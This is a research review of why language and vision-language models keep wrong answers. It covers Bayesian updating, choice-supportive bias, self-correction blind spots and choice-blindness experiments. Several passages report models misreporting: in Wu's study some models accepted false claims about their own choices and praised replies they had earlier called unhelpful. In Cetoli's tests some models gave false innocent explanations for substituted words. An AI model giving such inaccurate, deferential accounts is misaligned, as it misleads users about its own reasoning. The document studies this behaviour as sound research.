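# Post-hoc rationalization or failed belief revision? How to tell why language and vision models keep wrong answers

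## Why might a model keep a wrong answer?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A vision-language model does the same but also takes images as input. Both sometimes repeat a wrong answer after a user has supplied evidence against it. The model may be defending its first guess, or it may have missed the evidence or given it too little weight. The final answer alone does not show which of these happened.

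*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) uses a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where most people would expect a parrot. Suppose a user shows a model a badly blurred copy and asks what the bird is, and the model answers "a parrot". The user then uploads a sharp copy and asks again, and the model gives the same answer.

Models also make this mistake when there is no earlier answer in the conversation. Vankadaru and DuTell tested eleven openly available models under that condition, using clean pictures of this kind. The models favored the expected object over the one actually in the picture in 18% to 36% of cases, depending on the model. So some models that say "parrot" twice would presumably have said it if they had seen only the sharp copy.

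### What the model works from

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how a model generates text. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a vector (a list of numbers). A long series of layers transforms the vectors and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The system picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

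A model's context is the input it reads when producing a reply, and in a conversation this normally includes its own earlier replies. When the model receives the sharp photograph, its context contains the blurred photograph, the question, its first answer ("parrot"), the sharp photograph and the question again. The model therefore computes its second answer partly from its first.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share contained errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect.

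Something similar happens in ordinary chats. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had a second model check 729 replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it flagged 104 of them for wrongly carrying over material from earlier replies. In one case, a user asked for code using one method of analysis and later asked for a different method, and the model left a setting from the old method in the new code. The researchers retested 96 flagged replies with the earlier replies swapped for unrelated text of the same length, and the fault disappeared every time, so length alone is not the cause. But the swap also removed the material that the model could have carried over, so the test doesn't show whether it matters that the model wrote that material itself.

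Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This text becomes part of the context, so it can change the answer that follows. It can also be post-hoc reasoning, written when the answer is already settled. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a geometry problem posed entirely as an image. InternVL3.5 changed its prediction partway through its reasoning and arrived at the right option. Its predecessor, InternVL3, also chose the right option, but its reasoning never explicitly derived the geometric relation that the problem depended on. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

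Evidence in an image can be lost before it reaches the language model. In most vision-language models, a separate network called the encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model reads alongside the vectors for words. Three of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. When the researchers blurred the full-size picture, the shrinking removed most of the blur, and the estimated weight of clarity in the model's choice was close to zero (between -0.01 and 0.07). When they blurred the picture after shrinking it, the weight rose to between 0.31 and 0.33. Added sharpness can be lost in the same way, so a photograph that looks far clearer to the user may be hardly any clearer when it reaches the model.

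Confidence, finally, is the probability that a model gives an answer. Researchers read it from the output probabilities or ask the model to state it. Output probabilities attach to tokens and not to claims, so some conversion is necessary. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the total probability of all the ways of assenting, as(p), with that of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p):

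confidence in p = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model gives 0.60 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.15 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.25 to evasions, its confidence in "yes" is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8, excluding evasions. The confidence it states may be different. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can match its success rate when its stated confidence does not, or the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that the measuring procedure can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers. A study of how evidence changes confidence therefore has to use the same measure before and after the model sees the evidence.

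### How far should the evidence move the answer?

Bayes' rule gives the standard. Let A be "the bird is a parrot", B "the bird is an eagle", and e the new evidence, and suppose that these are the only two candidates. Then

P(A | e) = P(e | A) P(A) / [P(e | A) P(A) + P(e | B) P(B)]

Here P(A) is the confidence in A before the evidence, and P(e | A) is how probable the evidence would be if A were true. Only the likelihood ratio, P(e | B) divided by P(e | A), matters.

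Suppose a model has confidence 0.8 that a bird is a parrot and 0.2 that it is an eagle. It then sees a photograph that has probability 0.8 if the bird is an eagle and 0.1 if it is a parrot. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in "parrot" should fall to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.24, or about 0.33, so it should now say "eagle". The calculation is easier with odds. Confidence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 for "parrot", and because the photograph is eight times likelier if the bird is an eagle, dividing by 8 gives odds of 1 to 2.

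Suppose the second photograph is only slightly better than the first, so that it is twice as likely if the bird is an eagle as if it is a parrot. The odds in favour of "parrot" fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and confidence falls to 0.67. "Parrot" is still the better answer, so repeating it is reasonable even if the bird is an eagle. The model should change its answer only if the evidence favours "eagle" by more than 4:1.

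In the pirate case, if the confidence of 0.8 already rests on the blurred photograph, the sharp copy repeats some of the same information. To avoid counting the blurred picture twice, the ratio should measure how much more likely the sharp picture is if the bird is an eagle than if it is a parrot, given what the blurred one already showed.

The other complication is that the context contains the word "parrot", which deserves almost no weight as evidence. The model produced it from the blurred photograph, and given that photograph it was equally likely to write "parrot" whichever bird was really there, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The formal counterpart in Bayesian theory is the martingale property. When a learner predicts the next observation, treats its own prediction as data and predicts again, its predictions should stay the same on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments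 on simple statistical problems in which modern language models violate this property. However, it is sensible to give an earlier answer some weight when the reasoning behind it has been lost. Some coding tools delete a model's reasoning to save space, as Huang and colleagues note, and the answer may then be all that remains of a long calculation.

When Bayes' rule is written in logarithms, the log-odds after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the log of the likelihood ratio. Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar additive pattern. A clearer picture made a model more likely to settle on the pictured object, and a stronger expectation made it less likely to, with no detectable interaction between the two. Both effects held in ten of the eleven models, but together they accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation in outcomes on new items. This additive form matches Bayes' rule,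 but it does not establish that a model gives any particular picture the correct weight.

### Five explanations

In *justified persistence*, the case just worked through, the evidence is too weak to overturn the initial answer, so the model keeps it and lowers its confidence by about the right amount. Anyone who counts repeated answers without estimating the strength of the evidence will record this as a failure.

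With *unregistered evidence*, the information is in the input but the model misperceives or misses it. *Chartographer* (2026) tests for something close to this. It takes charts that a model has correctly answered a question about, changes the data so that the right answer changes, and asks the question again. Models sometimes repeated the old answer, which the paper calls a stale prediction. The paper suggests that the model may be insensitive to the visual change or may be relying on what it learned about the chart in training. More often, the models switched to a different wrong answer, so a changed answer does not prove that a model has read the new chart correctly.

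*Under-updating* means that the model registers the evidence but its confidence moves less than it should. In work that Vankadaru and DuTell cite, researchers could recover the pictured object from a model's internal activations even when the model named the expected object instead. The model had encoded the information, but other factors outweighed it. Poor arithmetic with probabilities would have the same effect. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models answering without written reasoning do not update accurately, even on a simple problem where a formula gives the exact result. Such a model may well keep a wrong answer without having any tendency to defend it.

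*Copying of earlier text* follows from how models predict. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) showed that a token becomes more likely in a model's output because it has appeared in the prompt, even if it was chosen at random. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same for whole sentences in 26 models. They put a statement before questions such as which country Tokyo is in. A false statement ("Tokyo is part of France") cut average accuracy across six models from 74% to 47%. Trust in the prompt could explain some of that drop, but it cannot explain why a true and irrelevant statement ("Paris is part of France") also cut accuracy, to 56%. Switching off 2% to 4% of the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, roughly halved the tendency to repeat the statement and barely reduced accuracy. So a model could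 repeat "parrot" largely because the word is already in the text, whoever wrote it.

*Rationalization* is the strongest claim. It says that commitment, the state of having given or settled on an answer, causes the model to misread the evidence or to produce reasons in that answer's favour. For example, after answering "parrot", the model describes the eagle's hooked beak as a parrot's beak, which it would not have done if it had not already answered. Post-hoc reasoning counts as rationalization only if the commitment distorts something, since a model may settle on an answer first and then write an accurate account of the evidence for it.

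More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they can produce identical numbers. Suppose again that a model starts with confidence 0.8 in "parrot" and sees evidence that favours "eagle" by 8 to 1, so its confidence should fall to 0.33. A model that under-updates might treat the evidence as favouring "eagle" by only 2.67 to 1. Its odds for "parrot" then fall from 4 to 1.5, which leaves its confidence at 0.6 and its answer unchanged. Another model might weigh the evidence correctly and get odds of 0.5, but the presence of "parrot" in its context triples them to 1.5, so it also ends at 0.6. A model that rationalizes might misdescribe the beak, therefore treat the picture as favouring "eagle" by only 2.67 to 1, and end at 0.6 too. Measuring confidence is better than looking at the answer alone because it can expose a model whose confidence has not moved at all, but it does not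 identify the cause.

A model fails to update when its confidence moves less than the evidence warrants. Rationalization is one possible cause, and missed evidence, poor weighting and copying are others. Asking whether a model is rationalizing or failing to update is therefore a badly formed question. A model that rationalizes its way to keeping "parrot" is doing both, and showing that it failed to update does not show why.

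An experiment can test whether committing to an answer changes how a model treats evidence. It would compare a model that has committed to "parrot" with the same model when it has seen the same photographs and is equally confident but has not committed. If both respond to the sharp photograph in the same way, even if poorly, commitment is not what keeps the answer in place. If the committed model responds less, commitment has an effect, but copying could explain it as well as rationalization could, because a committed model normally has its answer in the context as text.

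### Does a model have beliefs to revise?

All of this assumes that a model has something like a belief, which evidence ought to change. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute that.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that we may call a raccoon's inner state a "registration" or a "data-structure", but we still use the logic of belief to predict its behaviour from that state. The paper takes more specific criteria from later philosophical work: a system with beliefs should be sensitive to new information, sort new beliefs as they form, and show some logical consistency. These properties come in degrees, and a strict threshold would exclude many beliefs that people sincerely hold.

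The researchers then measured consistency in small models of about 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models gave the same answer to two phrasings of a question 69.5% of the time on one set of questions, but only 25.8% of the time on another. When a model correctly accepted a statement such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it was right about a consequence, such as "a viper has a brain", in 85.6% of cases. When a model got the consequence wrong, it should also have rejected the original statement, but it did so only 16.5% of the time. Hase and colleagues concluded that such models have belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. The result is five years old and the models were tiny by present standards, so the work's lasting value is in its criteria.

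Hofweber and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a model can carry information about the world without having beliefs. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but snow has no beliefs about it. Representing the world is not enough for belief either, since imagining also represents. A belief differs from a daydream in that being false is enough to make it defective. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have the function of predicting text, and they would still serve that function if a false picture of the world predicted the training text better. On this argument, such a model has no beliefs. If developers train a model further to be truthful, truth becomes part of the function of its states, and its beliefs at any one time ought to be consistent.

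Even for those models, Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms of revision such as Bayes' rule "do not yet apply". Revising a belief rationally means responding to evidence. People get evidence through perception and from one another, but it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. A model can process images without perceiving anything, as one trained on text and comic books would. Developers can change a model's beliefs by retraining it or editing its parameters, but those changes are made from outside the model.

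A common argument is that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, but humans track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce. A text predictor might also track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This reply works against the common argument but less well against Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a predictor may contain a true model of the world and deny only that truth is the standard by which its states succeed or fail.

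The objection bears on whether a model is irrational when it departs from Bayes' rule. Researchers can measure how far it departs without settling that question, just as they can check a barometer against the true air pressure without thinking that the barometer has a duty to be right. In a test, "evidence" can simply mean the text or image that the experimenter adds to the context, and an experimenter who built the problem knows the evidence's likelihood ratio.

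The measurement needs a stable quantity to measure, and capable models appear to have one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gave nine models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, some offered a bet at given odds, and others called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the responses and interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the other responses. It ranked pairs of responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of their variance. In the best models, one directly stated probability did over 90% as well as the number inferred from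 all the other responses. Weaker models were much less coherent, and often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt framed the choice as a bet.

In the same study, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had in its context. A belief in this sense belongs to a model together with a particular context, and adding evidence to the context can change the belief without changing any of the model's parameters. Hofweber and colleagues describe a different kind of change, which developers make to the model itself.

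Reported probabilities are still not enough to define belief. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, constructs two simple systems that receive the same evidence, update identically and report the same probability, but only one of them uses that probability to classify things. A definition should therefore cover a model's behaviour as well as its reports. It need not require perfect coherence, though. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the laws of probability.

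This report treats a belief as a model's disposition, in a given context, to answer, bet and act as if a claim were true. Beliefs come in degrees, usually measured by confidence. Using the word "belief" this way implies nothing about whether the model is conscious. Belief revision is a change in belief that results from a change in the evidence and carries over to whatever depends on that belief. A model that changes its answer from "parrot" to "eagle" but then recommends a diet of seeds has not revised its belief.

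## Do models keep an answer because it is their own?

### Hiding the initial answer

Unlike a person, who remembers choosing an answer, a language model has access to its earlier answer only if the answer is in its context. An experimenter can therefore delete the answer and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this to test whether seeing its initial answer makes a model keep it.

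In the first turn, the researchers asked the model a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They measured the model's confidence from its output probabilities, rescaled to roughly match how often it was right. In the second turn, the model saw either its initial answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice that agreed with the initial answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The researchers attributed this advice to a fictional language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The model then gave its final answer. The two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels make 36 conditions, and Google's open model Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

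Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the initial answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most of the gap came from trials with opposing advice, where the rates were 85.0% with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the advice was blank and the answer visible, Gemma never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues, who published a version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, call this a choice-supportive bias, meaning greater confidence in an option because one has chosen it.

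The bias also appeared in the model's confidence. Seeing the initial answer raised confidence in it by 0.21 on average. A model that started at 0.75, for example, would rise to 0.96, which takes the odds from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, that increase would require evidence eight times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, but blank advice provides no evidence.

A different bias made switching more likely. When the initial answer was hidden, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. With two options, advice should overturn an answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. Advice that is 60% accurate should therefore overturn only answers held with confidence below 0.6, but Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below 0.92. Even when the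 adviser was no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77.

These two biases partly cancel. If the adviser's accuracy is spread evenly from 50% to 100% and the model's confidence averages about 0.75, the model should switch about half the time when the advice opposes its answer. Gemma switched in 85.0% of these trials when its answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible, so seeing the answer brought it closer to the right rate. Its final confidence was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Models can normally see their earlier answers in a chat, and an experimenter who tested only that condition might conclude that the model was updating more or less correctly.

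Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed both biases. GPT-4o changed its mind so often after opposing advice that seeing its own answer made little difference (87.9% of trials with the answer hidden, 83.8% with it visible). With blank advice, it changed its mind in 35.2% of trials when its answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed its mind in 42.6% of trials when its answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. An earlier study of 19 models, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also reported that models may evaluate options in ways that favour their initial choices.

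This does not look like rationalization, because commitment did not make Gemma discount the contrary evidence. Gemma was just as sensitive to the adviser's accuracy when its own answer was visible, and it still overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. The visible answer acted more like a higher starting confidence than a filter on later evidence. However, the evidence was only a letter and a percentage, which are much harder to misread than a photograph of a beak.

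### What makes a visible answer stick?

The simplest alternative is that the model copies its earlier answer without using the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced the model's initial answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials but its own, correct answer in only 8.8%, so it was using the question and not just copying. The model could still have a weaker tendency to repeat text, which strong knowledge can overcome. It kept the planted answer in a quarter of trials, on a task that it otherwise always got right.

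The researchers also tested whether the bias arises because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the model's parameters. They invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the initial answer were both in the context. The bias was about as large as before: the model changed its mind 33.2% of the time when its initial answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

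In their most important control, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the initial answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with the model choosing a different answer in 33.2% of trials when the initial answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The researchers concluded that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own.

A newer experiment, by contrast, found that showing a model its earlier solution helped it keep correct answers, and that most of this protection did not depend on whether the solution was presented as its own. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model released in February 2026, on exam questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Ni recorded the model's reasoning and answer, then showed them to the model either as its own previous reply or as another participant's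 worked solution, followed by a note naming a wrong option. When the model saw the note without the solution, it ended up wrong on 27.6% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Showing the solution as the model's own reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points, and showing it as someone else's reduced it by 22.2. When the note came with a persuasive false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. Ni could not exclude an ownership effect of about five points.

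The model also kept more of its wrong answers when it could see its own reasoning. A short note naming the right option corrected 80.2% of wrong initial answers when the model saw no earlier reply, but 23.3% when it saw its own reasoning. Even without a note, the model corrected itself less often when its reasoning was visible. After adjusting for this difference, Ni still found a drop of 40 percentage points.

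The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the other model's accuracy was "unknown", but said nothing about accuracy when the answer was the model's own. The model may have ignored the other model's answer because of that label. They also showed only a letter, whereas Ni showed reasoning, which a model can assess regardless of who wrote it. Ni's closest condition to Kumaran's control, a bare answer from another participant, was inconclusive because about a fifth of the replies exceeded the length limit.

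Labels can also change how much weight a model gives to identical text. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven other participants agreed on. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the labels put the participants in the model's own group, and 7.6% when they put them in another group. With labels as arbitrary as "Group Blue" and "Group Green", the rate for the other group fell to 4.2%. Most of these differences shrank or vanished when the models reasoned in writing first. Kumaran's control might therefore have measured models giving less weight to an outsider's answer instead of more weight to their own, since either would produce the same gap.

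*Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven models with counterarguments to their answers, presented either without a source or with a statement that the model itself had produced the argument earlier. All seven were more likely to change their answer when told the argument was their own, by 7.1 points on average. If models were defending their initial answers, this attribution should not make a counterargument more persuasive. The result suggests that models treat "you wrote this" as a sign of reliability, which can support or undermine the answer they have just given.

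Models that defend answers because they are their own should also resist corrections to their own writing. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals. Models wrote drafts that broke an instruction, and the program confirmed that a small edit would fix the fault. The model that had written the draft rejected the edit 15.3% of the time, while a different model shown the same draft rejected the edit 20.4% of the time. The gap of -5.1 points has a 95% interval from -12.9 to +2.7, so the study found no sign of defensiveness, though it could have missed a small effect. The comparison is also imperfect because some of the other models were stricter judges.

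### Can it be rational to defer to one's own answer?

Kumaran and colleagues describe the bias as a drive for self-consistency, but they also suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. The second interpretation could make the behaviour sensible. Suppose a model gets a kind of two-option problem right 75% of the time, and its attempts go wrong independently. If a fresh attempt agrees with an earlier one, the odds are 9 to 1 that both are right, so confidence should rise from 0.75 to 0.90. If they disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

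This defence fails for Gemma in the latitude task. Gemma answered without written reasoning, and the second turn still included the question, so its initial answer added no evidence, just as the word "parrot" added none in the pirate case. Even two fully independent attempts would justify a confidence of only 0.90, but Gemma's average boost would raise its confidence to 0.96.

The defence is stronger for o1-preview, because two long pieces of reasoning about the same question can differ, so the initial answer may contain information that the second attempt does not reproduce. The model was right about 78% of the time, so it should have followed opposing advice in a little under half of the trials. It did so in 36.2% of trials when its initial answer was visible and 81.8% when it was hidden, so the visible condition was again closer to the expected rate.

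The models' behavior in Ni's results is also partly defensible. It is reasonable to trust a worked solution over an unexplained note from an anonymous participant, even if the solution turns out to be wrong. Qwen3.5-27B also responded to argument. With its own reasoning in view, it corrected 71.4% of its wrong answers when the note explained the right one, but gave up only 20.5% of its right answers when the note gave a false explanation. A model that kept its answers only because they were its own would not have distinguished so well between correct and false explanations.

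Training could also teach models to trust their earlier replies. This habit is useful when the reasoning behind those replies has been deleted, but wrong in an experiment like Kumaran's. A test of commitment has to rule out this explanation, for instance by assigning the initial answer at random.

### Errors in the model's own reply

So far the evidence against the answer has come from outside. A model can also fail to correct an error that it could recognize unaided. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one condition, the error was in the user's message and the model replied to it. In the other, Tsui wrote the error into the beginning of the model's own reply and let the model continue. The errors ranged from claiming that 1 + 1 is 3 to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defined the blind spot as

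blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. The blind spot was 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

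Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but did not start to on their own. This is evidence against a strong commitment to the error, since "Wait" gave them no information about the question.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Tsui also compared the activations of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models when the error was in the user's message with their activations when it was in the model's own reply. Shifting the activations along the average difference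 between these cases made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies.

The models had not written these errors, which were their "own" only in that the text was in the part of the conversation marked as the model's reply. The result therefore doesn't show that models protect what they wrote. The two conditions also gave the models different tasks, since a model has to respond to a message it has just received from a user but can stop when it reaches the end of "The answer is 3". Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker from the position in the conversation, and therefore attributes the effect to conversational role, not authorship.

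The effect is also much smaller for errors that models make themselves. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, perhaps because they did not know the right answers.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) give a more mathematical account of the blind spot in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They use a matrix to represent how an error spreads through a model's internal states, and measure how strongly the matrix amplifies errors by ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. In their theory, the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word such as "Wait" removes it if the word's strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But when ρ is at least 1, that threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would remove the blind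 spot. The proof also treats the user's error as fixed text and the model's error as a disturbance inside the network, whereas in Tsui's test both are text that the experimenter inserted. For these reasons, the theory does not explain the blind spot.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied wrong answers that models had produced themselves. They asked for things like a politician born in New York City and collected wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked separately, for example by giving a different birthplace for that politician. They then put the wrong answer back at the start of the model's reply and let it continue. Llama 3.1 8B took back 25% of these wrong answers, Olmo2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5 7B 11%. On a harder set of questions about the children of named parents, the rates were 15%, 2% and 3%.

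When models kept a wrong answer, they seem to have registered it as true in the context of the original question, even though they rejected it in another context. Yang and Jia tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained on other questions to tell from a model's activations whether an answer was correct. The probes gave high scores to the wrong answers that models kept and low scores to those they retracted. Shifting the activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, and shifting them towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero.

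Llama keeps wrong answers partly because it stops writing too early. In 74% of the cases about politicians and similar figures, it ended its reply immediately after the answer, which left no room for a retraction. Adding the word "is" after the answer forced it to continue, and it then retracted 57% of the wrong answers. But Qwen2.5 almost never stopped there and still retracted few, so stopping early cannot be the whole explanation.

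The result weakens the idea that a model defends an answer it internally represents as false. It does not rule out an effect of commitment, because Yang and Jia read the activations after the answer had appeared in the model's reply, and its appearance there may have led the model to represent it as true. Applying the same probes when a user supplies the answer would help separate these possibilities.

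### Reasons for choices the model never made

People sometimes defend choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by asking people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then secretly handing them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. When they missed a swap, many gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

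In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with 50 people who compared pairs of AI-written replies. They noticed 9% of 200 swaps. One participant picked a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer, was shown the other reply instead, and praised it as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

Wu then asked 15 language models to choose between two replies, calmly and falsely told them they had chosen the one they rejected, and asked them to explain why it was better. Nine models went along with the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. DeepSeek-V3 first described a reply as "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused and clear after being told it had chosen that reply.

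The nine models that noticed could do so by reading their earlier message, which people in the photograph test cannot do. When Wu removed the reasoning from that message and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case, since only four of the 15 models became significantly more likely to accept the false statements, and six still caught nearly all of them.

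The models that accepted a false statement gave reasons for an answer they had no commitment to, so a model can argue for an answer without being committed to it. These models may have noticed that the statement was false but gone along with it out of deference, since the user's question took the false choice for granted. That would be a different problem from defending a first guess.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" that 19 open models wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the models were still writing. The words that followed became less predictable in all 19 models, so the swap affected their output probabilities. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model, but stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%.

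Some replies gave an innocent explanation instead. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-72B apologized for having written "Rowboat". The people with the wrong photograph behaved similarly, but the models had no separate memory of the word they had picked. Their only evidence was that the word on the page was improbable. Typos and jokes are also far more common in text than live tampering, so Cetoli's models may have guessed reasonably.

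### How recent are the models?

Most of the models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards, though several of the open ones are from this year.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek 7B (which did not follow the advice) |
| Tsui | 14 open models without built-in reasoning; Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Yang and Jia | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Olmo2 7B |
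| Guey and Bougault | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Wu | Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Mistral Large and Small, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 32B and 235B |
| Cetoli | 19 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral, Phi, Yi and gpt-oss families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 |
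| Ni | Qwen3.5-27B |

The effect of hiding an answer also appears in a newer model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had models complete factual statements, then showed them three scripted participants agreeing on a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer on 8% of questions when its own earlier answer was visible, and on 89% when the researchers replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". The model had initially answered all of these questions correctly, so seeing its earlier answer helped it stay correct. Because Ni and Zou did not attribute the visible answer to anyone else, their result confirms the effect of seeing the answer but doesn't show whether ownership matters.

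None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, partly because of limited access. Tsui's method requires writing the beginning of a model's reply, which most commercial systems do not allow, and Kumaran and colleagues could not measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI does not release the necessary probabilities. Counting how often a model changes its answer requires neither kind of access. Anyone who can edit the conversation history sent to a model can hide its initial answer, or attribute it to another model with the same stated accuracy, and see whether the model still keeps that answer.

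## How closely do models update when new evidence arrives?

Kumaran and colleagues compared a model's confidence after a single piece of advice with the confidence Bayes' rule would give. In longer conversations, evidence arrives in many pieces, some of which repeat or correct earlier ones. Researchers can still check the model's updates exactly if they build a small artificial world, list every possible answer, and compute what the evidence supports after each turn.

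### Keeping track of what is still possible

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, a test that uses two such worlds. In Rule Discovery, the model gets a list of possible rules about three numbers, such as "the numbers are in ascending order". Each turn, it sees three numbers and is told whether they satisfy a hidden rule. In Circuit Diagnosis, the list contains possible faults, such as a dead battery or a broken resistor, and each turn gives meter readings. After every turn, the model has to name all the rules or faults that fit the evidence so far, and a program works out the correct set.

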